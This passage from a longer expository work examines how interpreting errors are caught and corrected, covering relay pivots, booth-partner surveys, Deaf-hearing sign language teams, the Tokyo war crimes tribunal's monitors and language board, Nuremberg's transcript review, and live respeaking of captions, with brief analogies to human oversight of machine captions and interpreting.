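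A pivot's language can also be too polished. Čeňková recalls that before the EU's enlargement in 2004, pivots aimed for elegant, idiomatic language, and their colleagues in other booths had trouble following it. Pivots soon adapted. In her 2003 survey, 25 interpreters explained what they changed when they knew others were taking relay from them. Fourteen broke up complex sentences and tried to be clear and concise. Seven said they always aimed to be easy to understand, partly because many of their ordinary listeners were not native speakers either. The other four changed little, except that they articulated more carefully and avoided expressions that only native speakers know.

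Aguirre Fernández Bravo (2022), in *Indirect interpreting*, studied the same relationship from the Spanish booth, whose members regularly both give and take relay. Six EU-accredited interpreters first discussed in a focus group what makes relay go well or badly in different kinds of meeting, and 30 professionals then answered a questionnaire based on that discussion. Starting with a focus group let interpreters, rather than the researcher, decide which qualities the questionnaire covered. But the survey measures what interpreters value in a pivot and can't show whether those qualities lead to fewer errors in the next booth.

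Surveys about interpreting in general tend to rank a native accent near the bottom of desirable qualities, but one of Čeňková's respondents said that accent made pivots working into a foreign language hard to understand. A relay-taker has to understand an unfamiliar accent while talking, whereas delegates can give it their full attention. If Gile's account of overload is right, even a small extra effort in listening could cause an error elsewhere in the sentence.

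Trainers and EU interpreters who met in Prague in 2000 agreed that the interpreter should start as soon as possible after the speaker and finish at almost the same time, even if this means leaving something out. They also advised keeping a steady rhythm with short pauses, pronouncing names, numbers and acronyms especially clearly, and emphasizing logical connections. If there is time, the interpreter should briefly explain anything peculiar to the speaker's culture.

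These recommendations conflict. A pivot who waits for the end of a long Czech sentence can turn it into two clear English ones, but every second of waiting delays the relay-taker. Starting at once forces the pivot to follow the speaker's word order and may produce the loose, hesitant sentences on Mackintosh's second list. Leaving things out saves time, but the relay-taker can't restore them if nothing shows that they are missing, as with the summer camps. Nobody has measured the best compromise, which presumably depends on whether the speech is mostly argument or mostly figures.

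Pivots can also do a few things that take almost no effort. Válková recommends that they begin speaking as soon as the delegate does, so that the other booths know the channel is working. They should say who is speaking whenever the speaker changes, and give document references clearly.

Bowen and Bowen argued in *Relay in interpreter training* (1986) that students must practise relay because meetings kept adding languages, despite strong advice against using relay systematically. Practising both giving and taking relay seems especially worthwhile, because a student who has had to interpret from a classmate's unfinished sentences has a good reason to finish their own.

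## Surveys and recordings of interpreting teams at work

In the experiment by Chmiel and colleagues, the acting partner wrote down every item on her list because she was following a script. At real meetings, partners decide for themselves whether to help, and some are not in the booth. Most of the evidence about what they do comes from questionnaires and interviews, in which interpreters report frequent prompting but much less correcting. Researchers have also filmed teams at work, but they counted the signals between interpreters rather than the errors the partner caught.

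### What partners say they do

Chmiel sent her 2008 questionnaire to 1,000 freelance members of AIIC, and 200 completed it. They averaged about 25 years' experience. She considered filming interpreters instead, but a day's recording would have covered only one conference, and she wanted to know what was normal across the profession. The 200 who answered may care more about teamwork than the 800 who didn't.

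She asked interpreters what help they expected from a partner and, separately, what help they gave. Most expected a partner to find documents (88%), write down numbers (81%) and supply missing terms (74%) at least sometimes, but few always expected this help. For numbers, only 11% did, while 60% said they always gave such help when asked. They expected less help with names, even though names often cause problems. 44% rarely or never expected help with people's names, and 53% rarely or never expected it with place names, perhaps because they find most names in the conference programme.

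The interpreters were more evenly divided about mistakes. Chmiel reports that 57% were willing to have a partner point out their mistakes, but 47% would rarely, very rarely or never do this for a colleague. Three quarters of the interpreters worked with various partners, so many must have sat next to someone with different preferences. If pairs formed at random, in about 27% of them the active interpreter would be willing to hear about mistakes but the partner would rarely or never mention them (0.57 × 0.47).

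The 47% can't be used as a value for t, the share of noticed errors that a partner signals in time. Chmiel asked what help interpreters gave "if asked", and an active interpreter who hasn't noticed an error can't ask about it. The question also didn't distinguish between a note written seconds after the error and a comment over lunch. A partner who always writes "14" when the active interpreter mistakenly says "forty", but would never criticise a colleague's grammar, could have chosen almost any answer. The figure is still good evidence that interpreters dislike criticising one another.

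Interpreters also use their time off the microphone for their own purposes. In the same survey, 90% went through the next speech they would interpret. Two thirds said they tried to listen so they could help their partner, but more listened to pick up terminology (91%) or learn about the subject (81%). A quarter read a newspaper and 13% did crosswords. Others mentioned sudoku, embroidery and sleep.

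To Chmiel's surprise, 45% of respondents said they left the booth, for example to smoke or make phone calls. She had asked what they usually did but not for how long, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the time partners were absent. But a partner outside the booth can't notice problems, and the active interpreter can't choose when a difficult passage will come.

Few respondents blamed tiredness alone. When asked whether they were too tired to listen when not interpreting, 47% said this was untrue and 48% said it was partly true. They reported turns of 15 to 45 minutes, with an average of 29. More than half always switched after a set time, so the active interpreter did not have to judge their own fatigue.

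### Why they hold back

An interpreter who worked in Paris told Chmiel that helping was almost impossible because "by the time you write down something 3 sentences have gone by". Partners there usually left each other alone. Another respondent said that at very difficult conferences any attempt to help could make the interpreter lose track of the speech. A third disliked unnecessary help because it broke their concentration.

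These complaints are about help in general, but they apply more strongly to corrections, because a partner can't begin a correction until the interpreter has said the wrong version.

The interpreters may be too pessimistic about prompts. In Chmiel and colleagues' later experiment, interpreters did considerably better on items their partner had written down. But that partner knew every number beforehand, which the Paris interpreter's partner would not have.

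Another obstacle is the audience. One respondent said that partners should never whisper suggestions, because listeners hear them through their headphones and start to distrust the interpreters. Another respondent pointed out that when a team does badly, nobody works out which interpreter was to blame. This shared reputation gives the partner a reason to help, but also a reason to prefer help that nobody outside the booth will notice, such as a note that prevents an error. Announcing a correction helps the listeners but also reveals that the interpreters made a mistake.

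Chmiel suggests that interpreters avoid pointing out mistakes because they don't know how the colleague will react. This is her interpretation, as the questionnaire didn't ask for reasons. It is plausible, because interpreters often share a booth with strangers, and a booth partner may later recommend them for work.

Local custom also affects whether partners intervene. Chmiel contrasts the Paris habit with Jensen's survey of thirteen interpreters, most of whom expected their partner to stay in the booth and help, preferably with written notes. She associates Jensen's findings with the American market. Thirteen people can't establish what a whole country does, but the contrast shows why an absence of corrections doesn't prove that partners noticed nothing, since in some booths they would have thought it rude to intervene.

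A person who monitors a machine doesn't have to worry about offending it, but a correction to live captions can still arrive too late, distract readers and make them doubt the rest of the captions. When monitors are reluctant to correct an interpreter, courts sometimes give them formal authority to do so.

### Partners in different buildings

When the COVID-19 pandemic moved meetings online, many interpreters no longer shared a booth or a pad. In *Szinkrontolmácsok együttműködése a tolmácskabinban* ("Cooperation between simultaneous interpreters in the booth"), Seresi and Láncos (2020) asked interpreters what support they gave each other, what more they needed, and what they missed when they had to work without a partner. Seresi and Láncos observed that separating the two interpreters also affected how they cooperated.

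*The pandemic booth* (2023) draws on a survey and interviews with nine conference interpreters in Austria. They had to discuss more before a remote conference, such as how they would hand over, and they used additional communication tools during it. They preferred to sit together even when the meeting was elsewhere, partly because this made it easier to cooperate. They also saw advantages in remote work, as did the interpreters in *Working at a distance from everybody* (Salaets and Brône, 2023), especially on platforms with an online booth.

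*Remote interpreting: a game-changer for interpreters?* (Donovan and Manzoni, 2024) cites a much larger survey of about 900 interpreters. Of these, 64% were happy to continue taking remote assignments, but only 26% preferred to do some of their work from home. They answered during the pandemic, when the alternative was often no work. Interpreters may also be willing to work remotely even if they get less help from a partner.

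A little direct evidence suggests that interpreting partners help each other less when they work remotely. A preliminary comparison of two meetings interpreted on site with five interpreted from home found noticeably less of some kinds of interaction and cooperation in the remote meetings. Seven meetings are too few to separate the effect of distance from differences in people, subjects and schedules.

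This is compatible with Chmiel and colleagues' experiment, in which interpreters got only about two fewer items correct per speech when the partner was moved to another room and limited to chat. The partner sent every prompt on her list in all three settings, so the experiment measured how much prompts helped once sent. If distance makes real partners send fewer prompts, perhaps because they can't see that a colleague is struggling, the loss could be much larger.

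Listening is another difficulty. Donovan and Manzoni note that many interpreters keep one ear uncovered so they can check their own voice. In a booth, a partner can do something similar, with the speaker in the headphones and the colleague a metre away. At home, both voices have to come through equipment. A partner who can play only one channel at a time has to choose:

- By listening only to the speaker, the partner can write down numbers and names but won't know whether the colleague has got them wrong.
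- By listening only to the colleague, the partner can judge when to take over and may catch an implausible statement, but is otherwise no better placed than a relay-taker.

Playing the second channel on another device solves part of the problem, but the partner then hears two voices in two languages and has to balance their volume. Anyone who checks machine interpreting from home needs the same two channels.

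### Teams of Deaf and hearing interpreters

Sign language interpreters can see each other work, and a hearing partner can sign a suggestion silently, but this does not necessarily make them more comfortable with being helped. Bentley-Sassaman and Dawson interviewed six Deaf and six hearing interpreters in the north-eastern United States about working together. They interviewed the two groups separately, so that nobody had to criticise a potential partner to their face.

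Several Deaf interpreters said that hearing colleagues felt threatened by them. Having a Deaf interpreter present can seem to imply that the hearing one doesn't sign well enough. When one Deaf interpreter, whom the study calls Dan, arrived at an assignment, his hearing colleague told him she didn't need him. He stood back and said he was there if she did. She changed her mind partway through, and he finished the job.

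Dan's tact may have avoided conflict, but it left the decision to his colleague, who was the person least able to judge. She had to realise that the deaf client wasn't understanding her before she could accept help. Until then the client had to put up with poorer communication, and nobody measured how much the client missed.

Four of the twelve interpreters, two Deaf and two hearing, recalled stopping the proceedings for a time-out because the teamwork was breaking down. A Deaf interpreter called Diana asked for a break when she saw that her hearing colleague, who was new both to the subject and to working with a Deaf partner, didn't know what to do. The two talked in the hallway, and the rest of the assignment went well. A booth partner at a conference can't call a time-out, because the speaker keeps talking.

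These accounts come from people's memories of assignments that went noticeably well or badly, so they can't show how often teams break down, and they probably leave out small errors that a colleague quietly fixed. Nine of the twelve had received no training for such teams before their first assignment, so inexperience may have caused some of the trouble. Experience can also be hard to get. *It's all about the Team!*, a small survey in Ireland, found that Deaf interpreters rarely worked in a team, and that hearing interpreters usually took the lead in organising one.

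Some of the interpreters in the American interviews welcomed criticism. Dan preferred not to work again with anyone who refused to give feedback afterwards, and another Deaf interpreter said that discussing his mistakes had helped him improve. Nine of the twelve thought that assignments went better when the team had met beforehand.

Hoza reached a similar conclusion about hearing teams in 2010. *Intentional Teaming* (Gajewski Mickelson and Gordon, 2015) summarises his two studies, one of which included interviews about what makes a team effective. The interpreters named trust and commitment to the team as well as skill. Hoza calls the result interdependence, meaning that both interpreters take responsibility for the interpretation, whichever of them is producing it. He recommends that teams agree on how to signal for support, how to offer it and what to do when something goes wrong.

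Gajewski Mickelson and Gordon describe a team that did this at a healthcare interpreting symposium in Minnesota in 2012. Before the symposium began, the seven interpreters sat in a circle and took turns explaining how they liked to give and receive feeds. They passed round a small object, and only the person holding it could speak. The organisers paid them for the meeting. Such a conversation would address the mismatch in Chmiel's survey, because nobody would have to guess whether a colleague wanted to hear about mistakes.

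The team reported very little conflict during the symposium. However, Gajewski Mickelson coordinated the team and Gordon interpreted in it, so they were describing their own team's success. Most of the core group had also worked together at the previous symposium. Gajewski Mickelson and Gordon did not count feeds or corrections, and without a comparison team nobody can tell how much the meeting helped.

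### Two conference teams on film

For *Interpreting in international sign*, Stone and Russell (2013) filmed two Deaf-hearing teams working in front of an audience in Canada in 2010. In each team, the hearing interpreter listened to English and signed it to the Deaf interpreter. The Deaf interpreter stood on the platform and interpreted it into International Sign, which signers from different countries use with each other.

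This is a relay in which the hearing interpreter is the pivot. Unlike the Czech pivot, the hearing interpreter can see what happens to a figure in the second link. The conference also provided live captions of the English, which a Deaf interpreter with a view of the screen could have used as a second source.

One team had often worked together in this way and shared a first sign language. The other team was working together in this way for the first time and did not share a first sign language. Stone and Russell counted the signals used to manage the flow of information in the two films.

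| Signal | New team, about 25½ minutes | Experienced team, about 23 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing interpreter marks a piece of information as complete | 111 | 86 |
| Hearing interpreter shows that a piece is not yet complete | 66 | 67 |
| Hearing interpreter nods, either to affirm the colleague's signing or to show that more is coming | 42 | 24 |
| Deaf interpreter asks the colleague to continue or repeat | 23 | 141 |
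| Deaf interpreter marks a boundary for the audience | 155 | 176 |

Stone and Russell call the signals in the fourth row feed requests. The Deaf interpreter made all of them, about one every 67 seconds in the new team and one every ten seconds in the experienced team. Many were used only to tell the hearing interpreter to go on, and 68 of the 141 were nods, so the higher rate doesn't show that the experienced interpreter needed six times as much help. The study doesn't separate requests to repeat from requests to continue, so it doesn't count the moments when the Deaf interpreter had missed something.

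It also doesn't count corrections or report how often the Deaf interpreter used one. The closest thing to evidence of checking is the slow nod that the hearing interpreters used to affirm the Deaf interpreter's signing. The new team's hearing interpreter nodded this way 22 times, and the experienced team's did so 11 times. A nod could mean that the hearing interpreter had compared the two versions and found that they matched, but it could equally be encouragement from someone already concentrating on the next English sentence.

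The new team's signals were sometimes ambiguous. Its hearing interpreter held the last sign in place 21 times to mark the end of a piece of information and 52 times to show that more was coming, and the two kinds of hold looked the same. The experienced team's hearing interpreter almost always held a sign to mean "more is coming" and usually dropped both hands to mean "finished".

The new team also used rapid nods that didn't seem to have an agreed meaning, and at one point the hearing interpreter asked, "Am I ok for you?" The audience could see all this. Stone and Russell thought the team looked busier and less relaxed, and that viewers might wrongly have doubted its competence. The new team had talked beforehand about supporting each other, but not about these signals. The experienced team had refined its signals over many assignments and deliberately kept them subtle.

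There was only one team of each kind, so we can't tell whether practice or a shared first language made the difference. Both teams also had more time than usual, because an interpreter at the same conference was translating aloud between French and English during the pauses. Nobody scored either interpretation for accuracy, so the smoother team, though easier to watch, could have made more errors.

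### Errors that interpreters fix alone

A partner deserves credit only for corrections that the active interpreter wouldn't have made anyway. Recordings of English television news interpreted into South African Sign Language give some idea of which errors interpreters leave uncorrected. The interpreters had more trouble producing the signs than understanding the English, and their most common slip was choosing the wrong sign. They mainly repaired wrong signs and misunderstandings that had changed the meaning, and left most other slips alone. Errors did not increase with time, which suggests that overload caused them more than tiredness did.

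It makes sense to spend scarce attention on errors that mislead people. The repaired misunderstandings are more surprising, because interpreters who have misheard something usually can't detect the error by checking their own output. Presumably they sometimes realised their mistake when the next sentence of the news made no sense. If so, a partner is most useful for misunderstandings that nothing later in the speech contradicts, such as a misheard quota cut of 40 per cent.

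Repairs are not always easy to recognise. In *Deep and Meaningful Conversation*, Leeson and Foley-Cave describe interpreting a master's course on meaning in language for two Deaf students in Ireland. When the professor spoke of "the effective use of argument", the tired interpreter used an Irish Sign Language sign meaning "quarrel". She realised it didn't fit and added the sign for "debate". She didn't apologise or cancel the first sign, so the students had to work out that the second replaced it.

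Different researchers might score this as an error, a repair, or a helpful explanation. If a partner had discreetly signed "debate" a moment earlier, the interpretation would have looked the same. A film of both interpreters would show the partner's prompt, but a researcher with only a recording of the output would credit the correction to the active interpreter.

The same two interpreters worked with the students throughout the course, and the four of them agreed on how to handle troublesome terms. For example, the interpreters would present the professor's English sentences word for word and then interpret the discussion about them. The students could also compare what they saw with their textbook. People who meet their interpreters every week, as conference delegates seldom do, can help prevent errors.

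### Errors that nobody noticed

Questionnaires and video recordings can give very different impressions of the same half hour of interpreting. In an invented example, an interpreter makes 20 errors and corrects six without help. The partner notices five of the other 14 and signals two to the interpreter, who corrects one, leaving 13 errors in the interpretation.

When asked afterwards, the partner may honestly report about five uncorrected errors and say it was best to let most of them go. A researcher who counts signals on film will find two, one of them successful, and may conclude that the active interpreter needed little help. Neither will learn about the nine errors that both interpreters missed. Errors of this kind don't appear in Chmiel's percentages or in Stone and Russell's counts.

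Somebody has to compare the interpretation with the original speech afterwards to find these errors, with time to replay both. Even a careful checker will overlook some, but if two people check the same recording separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

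Suppose that the first checker finds 15 errors and the second finds 12, and that ten errors are on both lists. The first checker has found ten of the second's 12, or 83%. If that is also the first checker's success rate for errors in general, the 15 errors are 83% of the total, which must be about 18. In symbols,

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

which here is (15 × 12) / 10 = 18. Together the two have found 17 different errors, so they have probably both missed about one.

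The method works for machine captions as well as for interpreters, but it assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. If some errors are hard for everyone to hear, the two lists will overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, both checkers find the same 12 obvious errors and miss the same six subtle ones. The formula then gives a total of 12 instead of 18, and the checkers wrongly conclude that they have found every error.

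## Court monitors with the power to correct interpreters

Booth partners often keep quiet about a colleague's mistakes because they are equals and will have to work together again. At the Tokyo war crimes trial, officially the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, a monitor had the job of correcting the interpreters. The trial of 28 Japanese wartime leaders lasted from May 1946 to November 1948. The monitor sat beside the interpreters and could correct them aloud in court without asking permission. This is probably the closest historical parallel to live oversight by a person with authority over the output.

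### Interpreters, monitors and a board

The Tokyo tribunal had the same headsets and microphones as the Nuremberg trial, which used simultaneous interpreting. But it decided that nobody could interpret simultaneously between English and Japanese, so its interpreters mostly waited for the speaker to stop. This left a gap after each rendition in which a monitor could speak.

Takeda (2007), in *Sociopolitical Aspects of Interpreting at the International Military Tribunal for the Far East*, describes three tiers of language staff. The interpreters were Japanese nationals without professional training, many of them diplomats. The transcripts list 27 who worked between English and Japanese, but only a handful did so regularly. Two to four shared each half-day session, in turns of about 30 minutes.

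Four monitors, David Akira Itami, Sho Onodera, Lanny Miyamoto and Hidekazu Hayashi, supervised the interpreters. All were American sons of Japanese immigrants and had spent part of their childhood at school in Japan. They corrected errors. According to Watanabe, in *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, the monitor also decided who would interpret in which direction, wrote down dates for the interpreters, and lit a red lamp when a speaker had gone on too long. If an interpreter got stuck, the monitor could call for a replacement.

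Disputes that the monitors could not settle went to a Language Arbitration Board. The tribunal, the prosecution and the defence each appointed one member. The tribunal's member, an American army officer known as the language arbiter, announced the rulings in court.

The language staff also had to teach the court how to use interpreters. In the first weeks the tribunal's president, the Australian judge William Webb, let counsel read long statements without pausing and thought a Japanese summary was enough. The first arbiter, Major Lardner Moore, and the head of the Language Section repeatedly explained why this didn't work, and the Japanese defence lawyers kept objecting. Within a year Webb was asking counsel to speak in short sentences and to hand over documents 48 hours in advance. These changes probably prevented more errors than any monitor could have corrected, because monitors could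 only correct what the interpreters had time to interpret.

### A question about the emperor

On the afternoon of 2 January 1948 the American chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, was questioning Hideki Tojo, who had been prime minister when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Keenan wanted to know what the emperor had told his closest adviser, Marquis Kido.

1. Keenan asked in English whether the emperor had thought a certain procedure very strange, and added that the emperor had said so to Kido.
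2. The interpreter got the first half right, but then asked in Japanese whether Kido had thought so as well.
3. Itami, the monitor, had heard both versions. He said in Japanese, "Didn't the emperor think so and say so to Kido?"
4. Tojo could then answer the question that Keenan had asked.

Neither Keenan nor Tojo was likely to notice this mistake. Keenan depended on a colleague for his Japanese, and Tojo heard a sensible question. If Tojo had said yes, the English transcript would have shown him agreeing that the emperor had complained to Kido, and nothing in it would have looked wrong.

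Itami's timing mattered as much as his noticing the error. He spoke before Tojo answered, so the error never entered the evidence. He also gave the correct version himself, whereas a booth partner has to pass a note and hope the active interpreter has time to read it.

### How many errors the monitors corrected

Watanabe went through the Japanese and English records of Tojo's examination, which took nine half-day sessions, and sorted everything the monitors said. She also counted the errors they let through.

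| | Interpreting into Japanese | Interpreting into English |
|---|---|---|
| Renditions | 1,178 | 845 |
| Errors the monitor corrected | 60 | 11 |
| Rewordings to make the meaning clearer | 81 | 6 |
| Explanations and instructions | 18 | 18 |
| Mistakes by the monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Errors the monitor left uncorrected | 34 | 27 |

On these figures, the monitors corrected 64% of the errors in Japanese (60 of 94) but only 29% of those in English (11 of 38). If no rendition contained more than one error, errors remained in about 3% of renditions in each language.

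The figure for English is almost certainly too low. The interpreters also interrupted themselves 53 times in English, and Watanabe counted about 43 of these as corrections. They look like self-corrections in the transcript, but Takeda compared the transcripts with the surviving sound film, which covers about a fifth of Tojo's testimony, and found that every such correction on film followed a whisper in Japanese from the monitor. If the same was true of the other sessions, the monitors were involved in 54 of the 81 cases (corrections plus missed errors), or 67%, which is close to the figure for Japanese. In that case, the transcript shows most of the monitors' English corrections as the interpreters' own.

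A success rate of about two thirds is far better than the 24% in the invented example earlier, where the partner noticed 60% of errors but lost most of the benefit in signalling them. The Tokyo monitors had a pause to speak in and did not need the interpreter's cooperation, so noticing an error was most of what they had to do. Their case is good evidence about how the arrangement worked, but much weaker evidence about the success rate to expect elsewhere.

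Tojo testified in the trial's twentieth month, when the interpreters were experienced and the procedures had settled down, but in the spring of 1946 the court sometimes got only a summary of what people had said. What counts as an error also depends on one researcher's reading of a transcript. Takeda found 51 corrections in the same nine sessions where Watanabe found 71. Neither total includes errors that both the monitor and the researcher overlooked.

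The two also differ on how much the uncorrected errors mattered. Watanabe calls them minor omissions and additions that had no significant effect. In an example from Takeda, Keenan introduced an item as "not unimportant" and gave the number of Japanese soldiers killed as 109,250. The interpreter said that the item was not important and that 19,250 had been killed. Miyamoto, who was monitoring, corrected neither error. A Japanese-speaking prosecutor told Keenan about the first and Keenan had it corrected, but he said nothing about the wrong death toll.

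### Corrections that nobody needed

The monitors reworded the interpreters' Japanese more often than they corrected it. Some rewordings were useful. When Keenan took up a metaphor of Tojo's and talked about "sticking a pin in" while mending a dress, the interpreter translated this literally, and Onodera explained that it meant making improvements from time to time. In other cases, Takeda could see nothing wrong with the interpreter's version and no improvement in the monitor's. She allows that a hesitation or an odd intonation, which a transcript doesn't show, may have prompted the monitor to step in.

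Some interventions did harm. On 31 December 1947 Keenan asked Tojo whether he had advocated peace terms with China while a huge Japanese army occupied much of the country. Tojo asked for a clearer version. Onodera, the monitor, restated the question and called the situation "contradicting", a word Keenan had not used. Tojo replied that it was not contradictory at all. He was arguing with the monitor, but the English record attributed the whole exchange to him and Keenan.

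Two days later an interpreter correctly translated "the turn of events" in the European war, but Miyamoto replaced the phrase with the Japanese for "turning point", in a sentence that Takeda finds unintelligible. He made the same substitution later that morning. Watanabe counts only two mistakes by monitors, both on 7 January, so these three bring the total to at least five. Even so, correcting 60 renditions was worth spoiling five.

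Takeda suggests that the monitors with the weakest Japanese reworded most because they recognised fewer ways of saying the same thing. Her tables also cover nine sessions with other witnesses in September 1947. One of the same three men monitored each session, so their averages can be compared.

| Monitor | Years at school in Japan | Rewordings into Japanese per session, Tojo | Rewordings into Japanese per session, other witnesses |
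|---|---|---|---|
| Itami | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Onodera | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Miyamoto | 5 | 15 | 7 |

Itami, who knew the language best, intervened least over wording both times. Miyamoto's high figure for Tojo comes from only two sessions, and he reworded slightly less than Onodera did with the other witnesses. The evidence that the most fluent monitors show restraint is therefore stronger than the evidence that Miyamoto intervened too much.

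### Who was trusted to check whom

The Tokyo tribunal would have preferred American interpreters. At an earlier American military trial in Manila, three officers appointed as interpreters had refused to take the oath because their spoken Japanese was too poor, and their replacements struggled. The tribunal therefore hired Japanese nationals. But the defendants included three former foreign ministers and 17 military leaders, so some interpreters worked at the trial of their former superiors.

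Takeda argues that the tribunal added monitors because it did not trust these interpreters to be impartial. It may not have fully trusted the monitors either. The American government had sent three of the four monitors to internment camps after Pearl Harbor, and the army had suspected Japanese Americans educated in Japan of favouring the enemy. On this reading, the white officer at the top was there partly to watch the monitors and partly to show that the Americans were in charge. Takeda found no document stating these motives, so she infers them from the arrangement and from interviews with two of the interpreters, one of whom, Takashi Oka, called the monitoring "a political matter".

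The hierarchy at the Tokyo tribunal was based on trust, and it put people poorly suited to catching errors at the top. Moore had grown up in Japan and spoke fluent Japanese, but Captain Edward Kraft, who succeeded him in September 1947, had studied elementary Japanese for a year. Takeda (2008) observes in *Interpreting at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* that during Tojo's testimony, people in higher positions had a weaker command of their second language.

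The interpreters, who were not supposed to speak for themselves, almost never objected to a bad correction. Masakazu Shimada, one of the most experienced, compared the interpreter to a racehorse that can't tell the jockey he is going the wrong way. In the one exception, an interpreter put the right word back after Miyamoto made his "turning point" mistake for the second time.

The monitors' superiors also could not judge their work. More than 90% of the corrections and rewordings were in Japanese, so the judges heard a constantly busy monitor and could easily conclude that the interpreters were poor and the monitor indispensable. Miyamoto may have intervened partly to look useful. A manager who counts an AI monitor's edits but cannot assess them could make the same mistake.

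The imbalance between the languages has other explanations. The monitors probably understood courtroom English better than the Japanese of generals and courtiers, and they could not correct the interpretation of a sentence they had not understood. They may also have made fewer corrections in English because the judges had little patience for hearing an answer twice. They also seem to have wanted Tojo to understand the questions. Itami once told him, "please do not misunderstand", and explained what Keenan meant, which sounds more like advice than correction.

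### Disputes that went to the board

Some errors were in the translated documents rather than the interpreting. Kido's diary recorded that the outgoing war minister had made a *naiso* to the emperor, proposing Tojo as his successor. In the prosecution's English translation, the minister had "secretly" recommended Tojo, which suggested a conspiracy. When Keenan read this out, the interpreter used the diary's original word, *naiso*, so Tojo could not know what the judges had heard until Itami told him. Tojo objected that a *naiso* was not secret, Webb referred the matter to the board, and Kraft eventually announced that the word meant "informal recommendation".

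In this case, a faithful return to the original had hidden the error, and only someone with both texts could expose it. Watanabe treats the case as an example of the system working well.

The next dispute went worse. Before Pearl Harbor, Tokyo had sent its ambassador in Washington a telegram containing a *taian*, roughly a proposal made in reply to another. American codebreakers intercepted it and translated the word as "counterproposal". In court, this was translated back into Japanese as *hantai teian*, or "opposing proposal", which sounded hostile. Kraft took *hantai teian* for the original word and ruled that it meant "counterproposal", then changed his ruling to "opposing proposal". Tojo kept pointing out that the telegram said *taian*. Kraft was in the position of a relay-taker, ruling on a translation of a translation, and the court moved on without settling the point.

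By May 1948 the board had made 433 corrections. When a defence lawyer challenged the phrase "light confinement" in a translation about the former Chinese emperor Pu-Yi, the board changed it to "protective restraint" the next day. The same lawyer complained that another translation used "abduct" for what the Japanese army had tried to do with Pu-Yi's wife, when the original Japanese meant only "take away", but that correction entered the record 16 months later. Kraft spoke on five language issues during Tojo's testimony, four of which had waited between four and 16 days.

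One correction came too late to be used. A translator had given the former foreign minister Koki Hirota the title "Supreme War Councillor" instead of "Cabinet Councillor". The Dutch judge, B.V.A. Röling, noticed that the document made no sense and had it retranslated while the judges were deliberating. His colleagues refused to use the new version because they would have had to reopen the hearing to admit it. The judgment kept the error, and the tribunal sentenced Hirota to death. Röling thought the mistake might have had some influence on the sentence, though nobody can show that it did.

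### Nuremberg's recordings

By contrast, the monitors at Nuremberg mainly kept the system running, according to Takeda, who draws on Francesca Gaiba's history of the interpreters there. They checked the equipment and volume and made sure speakers did not go too fast. They also listened for accuracy and signs of fatigue or stress, and could replace a struggling interpreter. Afterwards, interpreters compared the daily transcript with a sound recording and corrected the misinterpretations they found.

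Takeda sees no sign that suspicion motivated the monitoring at Nuremberg, and the fact that interpreters reviewed the transcripts supports her view. A recording also lets interpreters listen again, which they can't do in the booth. An interpreter who mishears a figure during the hearing may hear it correctly on a second playing.

The review could correct the record, but it could not undo a mistake's effect on the testimony. If a Nuremberg interpreter had made the mistake about Kido, a reviewer could have established later what the prosecutor had asked. But the witness would already have answered a different question, and the court would have had to recall him to get an answer to the original one.

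| Arrangement | When the correction comes | Cost in court time | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo monitor | Usually before the listener replies | Seconds each time, plus the pauses of consecutive interpreting | Errors the monitor doesn't hear or understand; the monitor's own errors |
| Tokyo board | The same day to 16 months later | Argument in court, then an announcement | Anything that nobody challenges |
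| Nuremberg monitor | During the session, by slowing the speaker or replacing the interpreter | Very little | Single errors by a good interpreter |
| Nuremberg transcript review | After the session | None during the hearing | The effect on people who have already heard the error |

The Nuremberg trial took a little over ten months and the Tokyo trial two and a half years. The monitors can account for very little of the difference. Watanabe's figures come to about 22 interventions per half-day session. If each took 15 seconds, which is a guess, they added between five and six minutes to a session. Consecutive interpreting added far more time. The tribunal said in its judgment that interpreting had at least doubled the length of the proceedings, and a member of the prosecution estimated that witness examinations went at a fifth of the normal pace.

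### Correcting the record in court today

American court interpreters now work under rules unlike those of either trial. Under NAJIT's guidelines, the partner needs the judge's permission to confer before the team can correct the record. This is slower than Itami's method, and too slow to use 22 times in a morning. But needing permission discourages the kind of rewording that filled the Tokyo transcripts, and conferring lets the active interpreter say that the partner is wrong.

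Interpreters in American courts also refer to themselves in the third person, as in "the interpreter would like to clarify", so that listeners can tell their words from the witness's. At the Tokyo trial, when Itami told the court to strike out the word "war" from General Sadao Araki's testimony, Webb had to ask whether the witness or the interpreter had said it. It was the interpreter's word, not Araki's, and Moore read the corrected sentence into the record the following day.

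In corporate lawsuits, a party often hires a check interpreter, who listens to the official interpreter and objects to errors. Takeda reports that one respondent in her 2005 survey of Japanese interpreters in American litigation had seen check interpreters raise trivial points just to show the client that they were needed. Miyamoto may have felt the same temptation. A check interpreter also has a reason to challenge errors that hurt the client and let helpful ones pass. If each side hires a check interpreter, each may catch errors that the other lets pass, but errors that neither side notices, or that matter to neither, will remain.

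Somebody then has to decide who is right, and the judge usually doesn't know the language. The Tokyo board under Moore is one model. Moore recalled that he let the prosecution's and defence's members agree on a ruling between themselves and then reported it to the court.

International tribunals could also check transcripts against recordings, as Nuremberg did. By the late 2000s, researchers had published hardly anything on systematic monitoring of interpreters at the newer war crimes trials, so there was little to compare with the two 1940s systems. A useful recording would need separate tracks for the speaker, the interpreter and the monitor. At Tokyo, the whispers that prompted so many corrections survive only where a film crew's microphone happened to pick them up.

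## Live human correction of machine captions and machine interpreting

The Tokyo monitors could speak during the pauses in consecutive interpreting. People who correct live captions get no pauses, but they can change the text, sometimes before anyone has read it. Researchers have measured how many errors caption editors remove and how much readers dislike waiting for the text. They know much less about people who supervise machine interpreting, which is harder to check because the monitor has to follow two languages.

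### Respeaking

In respeaking, a person listens to the speaker and repeats the words to speech recognition software, which turns them into captions. This works better than giving the software the original sound, because the software has learned the respeaker's voice. The respeaker also dictates the punctuation and can leave out the speaker's stumbles. As Sandrelli explains in *Interlingual respeaking and simultaneous interpreting in a conference setting* (2020), the respeaker then checks the text and sometimes edits it before sending it to the screen. The respeaker therefore both produces and monitors the captions, and can correct them without anyone else's cooperation.

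When a speaker talks at up to 180 words a minute, respeakers trail by as many as 20 words, or nearly seven seconds at 180 words a minute. They fall further behind faster speakers. At a conference, the caption may appear after the speaker has moved on to the next slide.

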